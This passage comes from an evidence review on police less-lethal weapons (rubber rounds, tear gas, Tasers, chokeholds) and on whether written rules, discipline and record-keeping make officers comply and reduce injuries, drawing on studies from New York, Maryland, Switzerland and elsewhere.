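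The hospital also saw only some of the people who were hit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 rounds hit people, 50 of them on the head. If 60% of the people hit on the head go to a trauma centre, but only 1% of those hit elsewhere do, the doctors will see 30 head injuries and about 10 others. About three-quarters of their patients will have head injuries, even though only one hit in 20 was to the head. The 78% in Los Angeles could therefore have come from widespread firing at faces or from a small share of bad shots. The doctors may also have missed some patients. One woman first said she had fallen, because her parents were at the bedside and she didn't want them to know she had been at the protest.

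### Eye injuries at the permitted distance

Switzerland has the clearest case of a rule that can't prevent the harm. Its police use rubber scattershot, which fires many small projectiles in a single shot. After shots from short range destroyed the sight of at least four people in Zürich in the 1980s, the authorities set a minimum distance of 20 metres. In *Risks and regulation of rubber scattershot in Switzerland*, the ophthalmologist Fierz (2024) counted 36 known eye injuries between 1980 and late 2023 and concluded that the projectiles can cause profound loss of sight even from the minimum distance.

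The energy limits help to explain why. Swiss authorities compared projectiles by the energy they deliver per square metre of contact area. They assumed that an eye could withstand up to 60,000 joules per square metre without being penetrated, a figure that goes back to experiments on the eyes of dead rabbits in the 1960s. The older Swiss launcher fires a pack of 35 rubber prisms. At 20 metres, each prism delivers about 39,000 joules per square metre if it hits end-on, which was acceptable by that standard.

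However, a blow can permanently damage the retina without penetrating the eye, so the authorities had chosen the wrong injury to guard against. The limit may also be too high to prevent penetrating injuries. Fierz cited laboratory work that put a 50% risk of rupture in human eyes at 36,000 joules per square metre, about half the figure for pigs. Such thresholds vary with the shape of the projectile, so we can't use them to predict what a particular prism will do, but they give no reason to think that 20 metres is safe.

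An instruction to aim low wouldn't help much either. At 20 metres the 35 prisms spread over an area about four metres by four, roughly one per half square metre, so an officer aiming at part of a crowd can't control where a person is hit. Fierz doubted that rubber shot could have enough energy to deter protesters without endangering their eyes. Distances assumed to be safe also failed to prevent severe eye injuries in Israel and Chile.

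Fierz's count relies on public records, the press and personal contacts, and it is probably too low because patients had reasons to stay silent. Some insurers initially refused to pay, and lawyers often advised people not to bring charges unless they could prove they hadn't taken part in a riot. The number of shots is also unknown, so the count can't provide a risk per shot. Swiss police also use single projectiles, and Fierz found no publicly known eye injury from one. This suggests that the choice of ammunition matters a great deal, although police may fire single rounds less often.

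### Tear gas and its canisters

Tear gas can hurt people through the chemical itself or through the canister that carries it. Haar, Iacopino and colleagues (2017), in *Health impacts of chemical irritants used for crowd control*, reviewed 31 studies from 11 countries. These covered 5,131 injured people, of whom two died and 58 had permanent disabilities. Only 8.7% of all the injuries were severe, compared with 27% of those caused by a canister or other munition hitting someone.

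Better compliance could probably have prevented one of the two deaths. A man in Bahrain stopped breathing after someone fired tear gas inside his home, and the reviewers identified enclosed spaces as a specific danger. The other death, in Nepal, involved a brain injury from a munition that someone may have aimed badly or fired at the person deliberately. Munitions hitting people caused 18 of the 58 disabilities, including four cases of lost sight and three of lost limbs. The other 40 were lasting breathing problems, psychiatric symptoms and skin conditions. A rule against firing canisters at people would not prevent those, but rules on the quantity of gas, ventilation and escape routes might.

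This sample is also skewed, but towards milder cases. More than 3,600 of the 5,131 people came from a single American study of pepper spray calls to a poison control system, where someone with stinging eyes is as likely to appear as someone with a serious injury. The projectile review drew heavily on surgeons and eye specialists, so some of the difference in severity between the two reviews reflects who kept the records.

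### Tasers and the 15-second limit

Tasers log their own use, and Maryland has required police agencies to report every discharge since 2012. The Baltimore Sun obtained the data for nearly 3,000 Taser encounters from 2012 to 2014. According to Government Technology's *Data Reveals Baltimore Police Frequently Use Tasers in Poor Minority Neighborhoods*, a reprint of the newspaper's investigation, officers exceeded the 15-second limit recommended by the manufacturer, the Justice Department and policing experts in about 300 of them, or one in ten. In 2014, officers fired at the chest in 119 incidents, although the manufacturer had warned since 2009 that this could cause cardiac arrest.

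The Maryland Statistical Analysis Center's *Third Report to the State of Maryland* (2015) recorded 977 discharges in 2014, so the 119 chest-shot incidents come to about 12%. The comparison is rough, because the state counted each device separately and one incident can involve several. The median cycle lasted the standard five seconds, but the longest lasted 179 seconds. A Taser set to Hard Stop would have ended that cycle after five seconds.

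We know about many of these breaches only because of the logs. In May 2014 a Baltimore officer wrote that a man at a restaurant had flailed his arms and been handcuffed. The officer didn't mention the Taser, which had delivered nine cycles totalling 52 seconds. An estimate based on written reports would not have counted this as a Taser use.

A long shock didn't always violate the officer's orders. Baltimore's Taser policy dated from 2007, and the commissioner who replaced it in 2015 considered it vague. Claims Journal reported another objection from Alan Goldberg, a police chief who spoke for Maryland's police associations. He said the data didn't show whether a "noncompliant" person had put officers in danger, or how often officers had controlled someone by pointing a Taser without firing it. Counting the times officers only pointed a Taser would lower the rate of violations per use, but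 there would still be 300 long shocks.

The Associated Press investigation *In Hundreds of Deadly Police Encounters, Officers Broke Multiple Safety Guidelines* (Seewer, Dunklin and Stevens, 2024) catalogued 1,036 deaths between 2012 and 2021 after officers used force other than guns. In roughly 440 of them, officers departed from recommended practice in three or more ways. Officers used Tasers in 538 of the cases, and in at least 180 of those they fired more than three times or for more than 15 seconds in total. They held at least 740 of the 1,036 people facedown, which can restrict breathing and strain the heart. In about half of those cases, police didn't turn the person over promptly after handcuffing them, although the Justice Department had advised doing so since 1995.

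These guidelines were not binding, and some departures from them were reasonable. In about 30% of the deaths with multiple breaches, officers or bystanders faced actual or potential danger, which may excuse an officer under the guidelines. The other deaths with multiple breaches, around 300, involved no such danger.

The officers' explanations cover most of the reasons for failure set out earlier. One in Colorado testified that nobody had taught him about the danger of shocking a person more than three times. His department's policy at the time allowed officers to keep shocking a person until their behaviour changed. A Michigan officer whose Taser hit a man near the heart said he had not aimed there and the man was moving. In South Boston, Virginia, three officers fired their Tasers a combined 20 times at a man on a hospital pavement, and continued after handcuffing him. One of them said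 there were eight pages of warnings and that if he followed every one, "I would not tase anyone".

### Counting uses instead of patients

Researchers can avoid part of the selection problem by starting with police records of force, whether or not anyone was hurt. For *Less-Lethal Weapons and Civilian Injury in Police Use of Force Encounters*, Petersen, Koper and colleagues (2024) asked American police agencies for random samples of up to 200 incidents in which officers had used a weapon on someone. Their main analysis covered 2,348 incidents involving less-lethal weapons in 17 agencies between 2015 and 2019.

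| Weapon | No injury | Injured, not hospitalised | Hospitalised or killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical agent, mostly pepper spray | 73% | 25% | 2% |
| Taser or similar | 56% | 33% | 11% |
| Impact weapon | 27% | 50% | 24% |
| Police dog | 18% | 32% | 50% |

Three people died, two after Taser use and one after a dog attack. They represent about 0.1% of all incidents and roughly 0.3% of those in which somebody got hurt. In the rubber bullet review, the share of injured people who died was about ten times higher. Selection probably explains much of the gap, but the two samples also differ in other ways. Tasers accounted for 72% of the incidents, and most encounters involved one person, not a crowd. Petersen and colleagues also grouped rubber bullets with batons and flashlights, so their impact-weapon figures can't be used to judge how dangerous the projectiles are.

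Police records have other problems. Only 26 of the 99 agencies that the researchers approached took part, and agencies seemed to differ in what they recorded as an injury. Officers also choose their weapons according to the situation, so the researchers adjusted for differences such as whether the person resisted or had a weapon. They estimated that dogs would hospitalize or kill 37% of people, compared with 13% for Tasers and 4% for chemical agents. Most of the ranking stayed the same after the adjustment, which suggests that the weapon itself makes a large difference to the harm.

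Nielsen and colleagues found a similar order of injury rates for three of these weapons. In the studies they rated as high quality, pepper spray injured 6% of people, electrical weapons 26.8% and batons 40.7%. Injuries from electrical weapons were mostly mild, such as punctures from the probes and bruises from falls. But none of the 19 articles they reviewed clearly described the local rules on when officers could use each weapon. Researchers have therefore counted injuries per use without recording whether the use was allowed. The Maryland data do record long shocks and chest shots, but they can't show how much additional harm these caused.

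### How much harm comes from broken rules

Combining the two kinds of record gives a rough upper limit on the share of Taser injuries that came from breaking two of the rules. In the incidents that Petersen and colleagues studied, 44% of people were hurt when officers used a Taser. Suppose that the Maryland rates applied there too, so that 10% of uses lasted too long and another 12% hit the chest. Even if every one of those uses injured somebody, they would account for only 22 of the 44 percentage points, so at least half of the injuries would have come from uses that broke neither rule. Most of these injuries are minor, and some are hard to avoid with a weapon that fires barbed probes and makes people fall over. We can't draw the same conclusion about the 11% of people who went to hospital or died, because there were enough breaches to account for all of them.

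For deaths, we can ask how many there would have been if long shocks were no more dangerous than short ones:

excess deaths = deaths after long shocks − deaths after shorter shocks × (long uses ÷ shorter uses)

With the Associated Press figures and Maryland's rate of one use in ten, the excess is 180 − 358 × (10 ÷ 90), or about 140 of the 538 deaths (26%). In Maryland, 11 people died between 2009 and the newspaper's investigation, five of them after shocks longer than the limit, which gives an excess of about four.

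These estimates probably overstate what the long shocks caused. Officers are likely to keep firing at people who keep struggling, and those people may already be in more danger from drugs, exertion or heart disease. The Associated Press also included people shocked more than three times, a slightly wider group than Maryland's. But the calculation covers only one rule, and some of the other 358 people died after officers had shocked them in the chest or held them facedown for minutes.

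The more the instructions forbid, the more harm we attribute to violations. If a manufacturer told officers never to fire, every injury would come from a violation. Eight pages of warnings have some of the same effect, and suppliers have a reason to write them. When the Taser's maker advised officers in 2009 to avoid the chest, it said in a memo that the main reason was defence against lawsuits. A fairer test is whether the officer could have followed the rule and still done the job. An officer can stop after 15 seconds and try something else. An officer can also easily turn a person onto their side once they are handcuffed and have stopped fighting, yet police failed to do this promptly in at least 360 of the deaths that Seewer and colleagues examined. Not all of those people would have lived, but they are the largest group in the evidence for whom following an easy rule might have helped.

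Swiss scattershot can also injure people when officers follow the instructions. An officer can obey the minimum distance and still blind someone, and the only way to obey a rule against hitting faces is not to fire at people.

The evidence on single rubber and foam rounds leaves a wide range of possible answers. Of the 53 deaths in Haar's review, 41 followed injuries to the head, neck, chest or abdomen. Obeying a rule to aim at the legs might have prevented about three-quarters of the deaths if officers aimed at the places they hit in all 41 cases, but none if all 41 came from stray shots. To narrow that range, police would have to record the distance and aiming point of every shot, including those that hurt nobody.

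## Does a stricter written rule change what officers do?

A stricter rule can change what officers do, but it doesn't always. After New York City's police department tightened its shooting rule in 1972, about 30% fewer officers fired their guns each week. The department banned chokeholds in 1993, but officers kept using them, and by 2009 it had stopped bringing charges against those who did. Studies of less-lethal force in other cities mostly suggest that strict rules work, but their findings are less certain.

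### New York's shooting rule

New York officers had to file a report whenever they fired a gun, so Fyfe could compare the 85 weeks before the 1972 directive with the 176 weeks after it. He had 3,827 reports from 1971 to 1975, and earlier records were too incomplete to use.

| Officers firing per week, by reason given | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons | 18.4 | 12.9 | −30% |
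| Defence of life | 11.9 | 9.0 | −25% |
| Preventing or ending a crime | 3.9 | 0.6 | −85% |
| Accident | 0.7 | 1.1 | +74% |

The shots that the directive newly restricted fell most, as they should have if it worked. Shots to prevent or end a crime were mostly aimed at fleeing suspects or fired over their heads. This category fell from 2.0 a week to about 0.5 even when officers who fired only warning shots are excluded, so officers were also shooting at fewer people.

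Some of the recorded change came from officers reporting shots differently. The number of officers who fired only warning shots fell from 3.6 a week to 0.6, while accidental shots rose by about 0.5 a week, including suspicious reports of officers stumbling on kerbs. Even if every additional accident was a disguised warning shot, warning shots fell by about 70%. Officers could also have relabelled shots at fleeing suspects as self-defence, but reports of self-defence fell too.

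A fall in crime doesn't explain the drop in police shootings. Arrests for violent felonies rose from about 30,000 in 1971 to 39,000 in 1975, and the number of murders changed little after 1972. The timing is a bigger problem for the study. Shootings had climbed steeply before the directive and peaked in May and June 1972, two months before it took effect. An unusually violent period is often followed by a quieter one, whatever the police do. Shooting incidents fell by 44% from 1972 to 1975, but by only 29% from 1971 to 1975.

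Fyfe's figures also bear on the argument that strict rules make officers hesitate and get hurt. Nonfatal injuries to officers in shootings and serious assaults fell from 4.4 a week before the directive to 2.5 after it. Sixteen officers died in the 85 weeks before the directive and 14 in the 176 weeks after it. Fyfe warned that other things had changed too, since the Black Liberation Army, a radical group, made most of its attempts to assassinate police officers in the earlier period. The figures can't rule out that hesitation led to an officer being hurt or killed, but they show no general rise in injuries.

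Police killed 1.6 people a week before the directive and 1.0 after it. At the earlier rate, they would have killed about 287 people in the later period instead of 184. For the same reasons, we can't attribute all of the roughly 100 fewer deaths to the directive.

We also can't tell how much of the effect came from the rule itself, because the same directive created the board that reviewed every shooting. By August 1976 the board had judged 2,155 shootings. It cleared 71% and recommended retraining for 18% and disciplinary action or criminal charges for 9%. Most of the others led to counselling or a transfer, which could mean losing a sought-after post in narcotics.

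A second directive in August 1973 clarified the wording and added local review boards, but its only new restriction concerned shots at animals. Shooting incidents then fell for six months, by at least as much as after the first directive. Fyfe had too few observations for a statistical test, and cold weather may account for part of the drop. Still, officers seem to have responded to clearer wording and closer review even though the rules were barely stricter.

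### Comparing departments

Terrill and Paoline's *Police Use of Less Lethal Force* compares 3,340 incidents across three American agencies with different policies, rather than one agency before and after a policy change. Officers under the most restrictive policy used force less readily than those under more permissive ones.

Officers used force in all 3,340 incidents. Researchers can use such records to compare the force with the resistance that officers faced, but not to count the encounters that officers settled without force. If a strict policy led officers to persuade more people to accept being handcuffed, those encounters would not appear in the sample.

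The small number of agencies matters more. If policy had no effect and the three departments differed only in their recruits, training or crime, the strictest would still have the lowest use of force one time in three. Thousands of incidents make the estimate for each department more precise, but there are still only three policies to compare.

Officers may accept some direction on how they use force. *Less Lethal Force Policy and Police Officer Perceptions* (2013) surveyed 990 patrol officers in three agencies. Those with a loose policy that didn't rank force step by step were less likely to think it adequately guided them on when they could use force. But officers didn't want a ranked scale that restricted their options too tightly.

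*The Influence of Agency Policies on Conducted Energy Device Use and Police Use of Lethal Force* (Ferdik, Kaminski and colleagues, 2014) found that, in a national sample, officers used electrical weapons more often at agencies with less restrictive policies. But those agencies also had fewer fatal shootings. Officers allowed to use a Taser early might end some confrontations before anyone needs a gun. The agencies may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for.

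If the first explanation is right, a department that restricts Tasers could reduce injuries but increase deaths. In the police records described earlier, 11% of people went to hospital or died after officers used a Taser on them. If a stricter policy prevented 100 uses, and officers used no other force instead, about 11 people would avoid hospitalization or death. One additional fatal shooting could outweigh that benefit. A department therefore needs to count all the force its officers use to judge whether a stricter Taser policy has worked.

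### Training under the same rules

The best trial evidence on training comes from Louisville, Kentucky, where police took a de-escalation course, developed by PERF, that teaches officers to slow an encounter down, keep their distance and talk. The department trained its divisions in stages and in random order, so researchers could compare divisions that had taken the course with those still waiting. *Assessing the Impact of De-escalation Training on Police Behavior* (Engel, Corsaro and colleagues, 2022) reports that uses of force fell by about 28%, injuries to citizens by 26% and injuries to officers by 36%.

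This design is stronger than Fyfe's because a citywide change in crime would affect trained and untrained divisions alike. But the trial covers only one department, and it can't show how long the effect lasts, because once every division had taken the course, no untrained division was left for comparison. Even so, the fall in officer injuries is hard to reconcile with the idea that restraint puts officers in danger. Training may also help officers who want to follow the rule but don't know how to do so in a struggle, which is the problem that punishment handles worst.

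### The chokehold ban

New York's police academy once taught chokeholds as an alternative to lethal force. A 1985 order restricted them to cases where someone's life was in danger and no safer hold would work. In 1993 the department removed that exception. Its patrol guide banned chokeholds and defined them to include "any pressure to the throat or windpipe, which may prevent or hinder breathing".

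John Timoney, then a police chief, told reporters that the chokehold ban meant "stay the hell away from the neck". Police unions objected that it could endanger officers. Timoney also said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which a chokehold might be legitimate, and that the department would judge each case on its merits. So from the start, officers had reason to hope for an exception that the written policy did not include.

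The Civilian Complaint Review Board's *A Mutated Rule* (2014) examined the outcomes of 1,128 chokehold allegations in 1,082 cases that the board closed between January 2009 and June 2014.

| Outcome | Meaning | Allegations |
|---|---|---|
| Not fully investigated | For example, the complainant withdrew or could not be reached | 608 |
| Unsubstantiated | Not enough evidence either way | 240 |
| Unfounded | More likely than not, it did not happen | 193 |
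| Substantiated | More likely than not, it happened and was misconduct | 10 |
| Other | For example, nobody could identify the officer | 77 |

The board substantiated 1.9% of fully investigated allegations that officers broke the flat ban, compared with 1.8% for all allegations of force. The ban was therefore no easier to enforce than the department's general rules on force.

An unsubstantiated complaint leaves open whether the officer was guilty. In a typical case, the complainant says the officer squeezed their neck, the officer denies it, and there is no video or independent witness. Of the 520 allegations the board fully investigated, it substantiated 10 and could not decide 240. Even if the board decided the rest correctly, the share of these cases in which officers used a chokehold could be anywhere from 2% to 48%. The Police Benevolent Association has complained of "second-guessing"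 and noted that 85% of the allegations closed in 2025 were not substantiated, but that figure combines allegations the board rejected with allegations it could not decide.

### How the definition narrowed

The rule covered pressure that may hinder breathing, but the judges in the department's disciplinary cases increasingly asked whether the officer had actually stopped someone from breathing, and whether the officer had meant to.

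In a 2005 case, a man stopped on suspicion of smoking marijuana said an officer had held him in a chokehold for 10 to 15 seconds, and a witness confirmed it. The officer admitted that his arm might have touched the man's throat. The judge acquitted the officer because there was not enough proof that the contact was intentional, prolonged or designed to affect breathing, although the patrol guide contained none of those conditions.

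Investigators then began to apply the judges' definition. In one case, three officers denied choking a man on purpose, although one said his hand might have slipped up to the man's neck. A witness said the man's eyes had rolled back. Investigators cited the 2005 decision and found no evidence that the officers had intended to cut off his air, and the board left the allegation unsubstantiated. In another case, an investigator recommended rejecting the allegation because the man had screamed during the hold and so must have been able to breathe. Two board members disagreed and voted to leave it unsubstantiated. A lung specialist later told ProPublica that being able to speak doesn't show that a person is getting enough air.

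The outcome of a chokehold complaint came to depend on who handled it. One team of investigators classified 37% of its fully investigated chokehold allegations as unsubstantiated, while another classified 62% that way. An internal audit also found 156 possible chokeholds that investigators had recorded as ordinary force or ignored. The department's prosecutors often charged officers with excessive force without using the word "chokehold". Years later, colleagues told one of the board's own prosecutors that a defence lawyer might accept a penalty of 15 vacation days if the prosecutor dropped the word from the charge.

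Some officers used their own narrow definitions of a chokehold. One admitted to a "headlock" but didn't consider it a chokehold because he thought the man could breathe. Another held a man in what he called a "face lock" until the man went limp, and mistook the limpness for resistance. In 2018 a detective, Fabio Nunez, told investigators that a chokehold requires two arms. The rule may have failed with these officers partly because they read it differently from the people who wrote it.

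### What a chokehold cost the officer

As the definition narrowed, the department's prosecutors first lost their cases and then stopped bringing them.

| Period | Allegations substantiated | Formal charges | Guilty verdicts or pleas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2002 | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| 2003–2008 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| January 2009–March 2013 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

From April 2013 the board's own lawyers could prosecute such cases, and they received three more by June 2014. The New York City Department of Investigation's *Observations on Accountability and Transparency in Ten NYPD Chokehold Cases* (2015) describes what happened in all ten cases from 2009 onwards. The board had recommended formal charges in nine of them.

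The police commissioner decided six of the ten cases. In all six he was more lenient than the board had recommended, and he gave no reasons. The heaviest penalty was the loss of five vacation days, for a detective who had squeezed a man's Adam's apple. Three officers received "instructions", meaning retraining, and two received no penalty, including one seen on a school video gripping a student's neck. In the other four cases, one officer died before the department reached a decision, another was acquitted at trial, the board's lawyers declined to pursue the chokehold charge against a third, and the last case was still awaiting trial.

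These figures fit into the deterrence calculation. The board substantiated 10 of 1,128 allegations, or 0.89%. One of those 10 cases had led to the loss of vacation by January 2015, and the loss was five days:

0.0089 × 0.10 × 5 days = about 0.004 days

That is about two minutes of an eight-hour shift for each alleged chokehold.

The estimate is rough, because many of the allegations may have been false and many people who were choked never complained. Even if only one allegation in ten was true and every real chokehold led to a complaint, the expected penalty would still be only about 21 minutes. The estimate also leaves out retraining, the stress of an investigation and the small chance of a career-ending disaster. But an officer who thought a chokehold would end a struggle quickly had little to fear from the penalty.

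Heavier penalties alone would have made little difference. Had all ten officers lost 20 vacation days, the penalty would have averaged about an hour and a half of vacation per allegation. The department needed to establish what had happened in far more cases, as it had with shootings. The firearms board of the 1970s recommended discipline or criminal charges in 9% of the shootings it judged, even though most were within the rules. The complaint board recommended discipline in 0.9% of chokehold allegations.

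Weak penalties don't explain the whole problem. Joe Esposito, the department's highest-ranking uniformed officer from 2000 to 2013, told ProPublica that it was almost impossible to arrest a resisting person without some kind of bear hug or arm lock, and in a struggle an officer's arm can slip to the neck. But Wilbur Chapman, who once ran the department's training, said he had never used a chokehold even when the department accepted them, and that officers should keep a fight from getting that far. Some officers also had time to try something else. In several of the ten substantiated cases, the New York City Department of Investigation found that the chokehold was the officer's first use of physical force against someone who had resisted only in words.

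### Since Eric Garner's death

In July 2014 Eric Garner died on Staten Island after Officer Daniel Pantaleo put an arm around his neck during an arrest over untaxed cigarettes. Garner repeatedly said he couldn't breathe, and the medical examiner ruled his death a homicide. The NYPD fired Pantaleo five years later (Hays and Sisak, *Why NYPD Fired Officer 5 Years After Eric Garner’s Chokehold Death*, 2019).

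After Garner's death, the complaint board told its investigators to treat any touching of the neck that could restrict breathing or blood flow as a chokehold. The board received 880 chokehold complaints between the death and June 2020 and substantiated 40 chokeholds, according to a 2021 investigation by ProPublica and the news site The City. That is about 4.5%, compared with roughly 0.9% of cases in the earlier period. More video probably also contributed to the increase.

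The penalties stayed light. None of the officers in those 40 cases had been fired by the time of the investigation, and most had lost vacation days or received no punishment. The department was not always to blame, since in 17 of the 27 cases that had reached a final outcome, the board or its prosecutors had asked for lost vacation at most. Past leniency held down later penalties. The board's executive director, Jonathan Darche, explained that asking for penalties out of line with past ones would make the board less credible and could lose cases.

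Meanwhile, police leaders brought back the exception the department had removed in 1993. Commissioner William Bratton told the City Council in 2015 that officers could use chokeholds in "exigent circumstances", such as to save a life. The next year the department said it would review each chokehold to decide whether it was reasonable and justified. Bratton then overturned a guilty verdict because the officer had faced extreme danger in a long struggle. His decision may have been fair to the officer, but it also gave other officers reason to think the ban had exceptions.

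Complaint counts give a rough idea of how conduct changed. The board received 82 chokehold complaints in 2001, 240 in 2009 and 157 in 2012. The 880 complaints after Garner's death average about 147 a year. Gothamist's *Has policing changed since Eric Garner was killed?* (2024) reports totals of 244 for 2014 and 230 for 2023, with about 3% substantiated.

Jill Snider, a former New York officer, told Gothamist that chokehold complaints fell after Garner's death because police took more care when they saw a colleague's career at risk. The article linked the later rise to more arrests for minor crimes. Snider said the rise didn't necessarily mean police were breaking the rules more often, because people don't know the difference between a chokehold and the takedowns officers use during arrests. So chokeholds may not have returned to their old level, even though complaints nearly have.

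In January 2021 the department adopted guidelines that make dismissal the standard penalty for a chokehold, or forced resignation if there are mitigating circumstances. How much this deters officers depends on how often the commissioner imposes the penalty. Suppose an officer values the job at 2,000 days' pay, an invented figure, and 3% of chokeholds lead to a finding of guilt. If the commissioner dismissed every officer found guilty, the expected cost of a chokehold would be 60 days' pay. If the commissioner dismissed one in 20 of them, it would be three days' pay. A penalty this severe may also make judges more reluctant to convict. Complaints in 2023 were well above their average for the six years after Garner's death, so the guidelines alone have not kept them down.

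### Why officers followed one rule and not the other

New York's bans on chokeholds and warning shots were both clear on paper, but people applied them differently. The chokehold ban could have been nearly as simple to enforce as the ban on warning shots if judges had asked only whether the officer pressed on the neck. Instead, they also asked about intent and the effect on breathing, so guilt depended on things a witness usually can't see.

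Shootings and chokeholds also leave different evidence. People hear a gunshot, and an officer who fires is missing a round. A chokehold may leave no mark, and a camera on the officer's chest is unlikely to capture it. About 71% of the alleged chokeholds between 2009 and 2014 occurred in encounters that ended in an arrest, so the main witness was often someone the police had accused of a crime.

Support from senior leaders differed just as much. The department's highest-ranking officer chaired the firearms board, and shooting cases led to retraining, transfers and charges often enough for officers to notice. In chokehold cases, the commissioner repeatedly set aside the complaint board's recommendations.

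Because all these conditions differed at once, comparing the two bans can't show which mattered most. The history of the chokehold ban helps somewhat, because its central wording stayed the same while other things changed. Between 2001 and 2009, as guilty verdicts became rarer, chokeholds rose from 3.8% to 6.0% of all force complaints. Complaints then fell when Garner's death made officers fear for their careers, but they rose again despite better evidence. The department finished issuing body cameras in 2019, and the complaint board reaches a firm conclusion in 77% of cases with their footage and 25% without it. Complaint counts are an imperfect measure, but this pattern suggests that officers respond mainly to what they expect the department to do to them.

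The commissioner has recently followed the board's recommendations more often, which may provide a better test. According to the Civilian Complaint Review Board's *Annual Report 2025*, the department dismissed 890 disciplinary cases of all kinds in 2024, saying the board had sent them too close to an 18-month legal deadline. The commissioner, Jessica Tisch, ended that practice in 2025. If the change lasts and extends to chokeholds, and officers come to expect it, complaints should fall even if the rule stays the same.

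## Does recording and reviewing each use improve compliance?

Recording each use seems to make officers more careful mainly when they expect somebody to read the record and act on it. New York's police became more selective about whom they stopped on the day they first had to explain each stop to a supervisor, but body cameras made little difference to the use of force in Washington, D.C. Northern Ireland goes further than either city by having an independent ombudsman review each police use of baton rounds. The ombudsman has repeatedly found their use justified, which could reflect good conduct or weak scrutiny.

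### Explaining a stop to a supervisor

American police may briefly stop someone they reasonably suspect of a crime. In 2011 New York officers did this nearly 700,000 times, and many claimed that reporting too few stops could damage their careers. They recorded each stop on a form with short fields and tick boxes. They also had to write the details in a notebook but didn't have to hand the notes in. On 5 March 2013 the chief of patrol ordered them to photocopy their notes on each stop and give the copies to a supervisor after the shift.

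Mummolo (2018), in *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform*, studied about 830,000 stops between 2008 and 2015 in which the officer suspected someone of carrying an illegal weapon. He measured the hit rate, the share of these stops in which the officer found a weapon. Before the order, the hit rate was about 3.5% and had barely changed for years. On the day of the order, it rose by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the statistical model.

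The hit rate rose because officers made fewer stops while finding about as many weapons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officers make 400 stops a day and find 14 weapons, a hit rate of 3.5%. If they skip the 100 least promising stops and still find 14 weapons, the rate rises to 4.7%. In most of Mummolo's models, officers made between 50 and 120 fewer weapon stops a day after the order, while the number that turned up a weapon didn't detectably change. Making fewer stops wasn't enough by itself to raise the rate. Officers had also cut back sharply in 2012, before the order, and the hit rate had stayed about the same.

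Mummolo compared the days just before and just after the order, so gradual changes in crime or staffing can't explain the jump. Officers also had little chance to prepare, because the order came one day after lawyers suing the city over its stops asked a court for much the same thing.

The improvement doesn't seem to come from officers recording unsuccessful weapon stops under other suspected crimes. That would have increased the number of stops in those categories and lowered their hit rates, and neither happened. Mummolo couldn't rule out that officers had stopped reporting unsuccessful stops altogether, but he found nearly the same jump among uniformed officers, who are easier to identify if someone complains. Several of the six officers he interviewed said they had become more cautious because they expected closer scrutiny, and one remembered thinking, "They're really watching us now."

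The hit rate doesn't measure compliance, since a stop can be lawful even if the officer finds nothing. The study also measures only the immediate effect, because a court ruling, a new mayor and a new police commissioner soon followed. Mummolo found no rise in homicides after the order, which counts against the idea that closer scrutiny makes officers dangerously hesitant. But officers found fewer weapons in later years, and he couldn't rule out the order as a cause. He also found no sign that the order closed the racial gap in hit rates.

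### Supervisors who approve almost everything

Reported stops in New York had fallen below 30,000 a year by 2025, according to a police spokesperson quoted in *NYPD units continued unconstitutional stops in 2025, federal monitor finds* (Powelson, 2026). Supervisors still review the stops, and so does a team led by Mylan Denerstein, a lawyer who monitors the department for a federal court. *2025 End of Year Monitor Update* (Denerstein, 2026) compares the verdicts of four sets of reviewers for the first half of 2025. A frisk is a pat-down for weapons, and a search is more extensive.

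| Reviewer | Stops judged lawful | Frisks judged lawful | Searches judged lawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers' direct supervisors | 99% | 95% | 94% |
| Local commanders | 92% | 88% | 86% |
| Police department's auditors | 92% | 81% | 82% |
| Court's monitor | 89% | 73% | 73% |

If the monitor is right, direct supervisors caught at most one unlawful stop in eleven. Reviewers who worked closer to the officers approved more of the stops. Some may have honestly disagreed about the law, but the findings of the department's own auditors were much closer to the monitor's than to the supervisors'.

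The monitor had a similar problem with stops that officers never reported. Denerstein (2026), in *Compliance Snapshot of NYPD’s Stop, Frisk, and Search Practices*, found no report for 7 of 38 stops (18%) in the last quarter of 2025, down from 27% a year earlier. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 33%. Among reported stops, 91% were lawful. If officers report 82% of their stops, the compliance rate for all stops could be anywhere from 75% to 93%, depending on how many unreported stops were lawful. That range excludes stops for which officers never switched on their cameras.

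Officers often faced little consequence when auditors found a violation. In the first half of 2025, the department's auditors identified 305 unlawful stops. Local commanders took no action on 97 of them and rejected the auditors' conclusion on another 29. They gave the officer instructions in 150 cases, entered a note in a feedback system in 21, and imposed formal discipline in only eight.

Events in southern Brooklyn suggest that commanders can improve compliance. Police headquarters called in the area's commanders in December 2024 and January 2025 because their officers were failing to document stops. The commanders had responded mostly with instruction and retraining. By the third meeting, in March, they were disciplining or reassigning officers with repeated failings and had disbanded one team. A review for that meeting found missing paperwork in only 1% of encounters. Headquarters called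 them in a fourth time in January 2026 because they had stopped disciplining repeat offenders. The improvement coincided with the penalties, but the evidence is thin because it comes from one part of one city and Denerstein doesn't compare it with areas that headquarters left alone.

Powelson reported that from March 2023 to March 2026 the department's routine audits did not cover its citywide Community Response Team, a unit that makes many stops on its own initiative. At the end of 2025, 83% of stops by this and similar specialised units were lawful, compared with 94% of those by regular patrol officers.

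### Reporting a pointed gun

Since January 2013, Dallas police have had to file a report whenever they point a gun at someone. *Can police shootings be reduced* (Shjarback et al., 2021) examined the rule's effect, and the blog Grits for Breakfast (2021) reprinted the researchers' newspaper summary of the results. Officers shot people an average of 15.3 times a year in the ten years before the rule and 13.0 times a year in the six years after it. Among shootings that involved a real or supposed gun, the share in which the officer had mistaken a harmless object, such as a phone, for a gun fell from 18% to 4%. The share of shootings in which an officer got hurt didn't rise.

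These results are weaker than they look. If shootings happen independently of one another, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as that between 15.3 and 13.0 about one time in four. There was a statistically significant decline, but it began only in late 2015, almost three years after the rule. By then American police were under much more public scrutiny after the killing of Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014. There were about 78 shootings after the rule, so 4% is at most three mistaken shootings.

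A broader comparison found a similar pattern. Jay Jennings and Meghan Rubado, writing in Good Authority, used 5,141 fatal police shootings between 2000 and 2015 to estimate death rates for more than 1,100 American departments. In 2013, about 46% of departments required a report whenever an officer drew a gun, and these had significantly lower death rates. No other policy they examined had this association. The rule was not associated with the number of officers killed.

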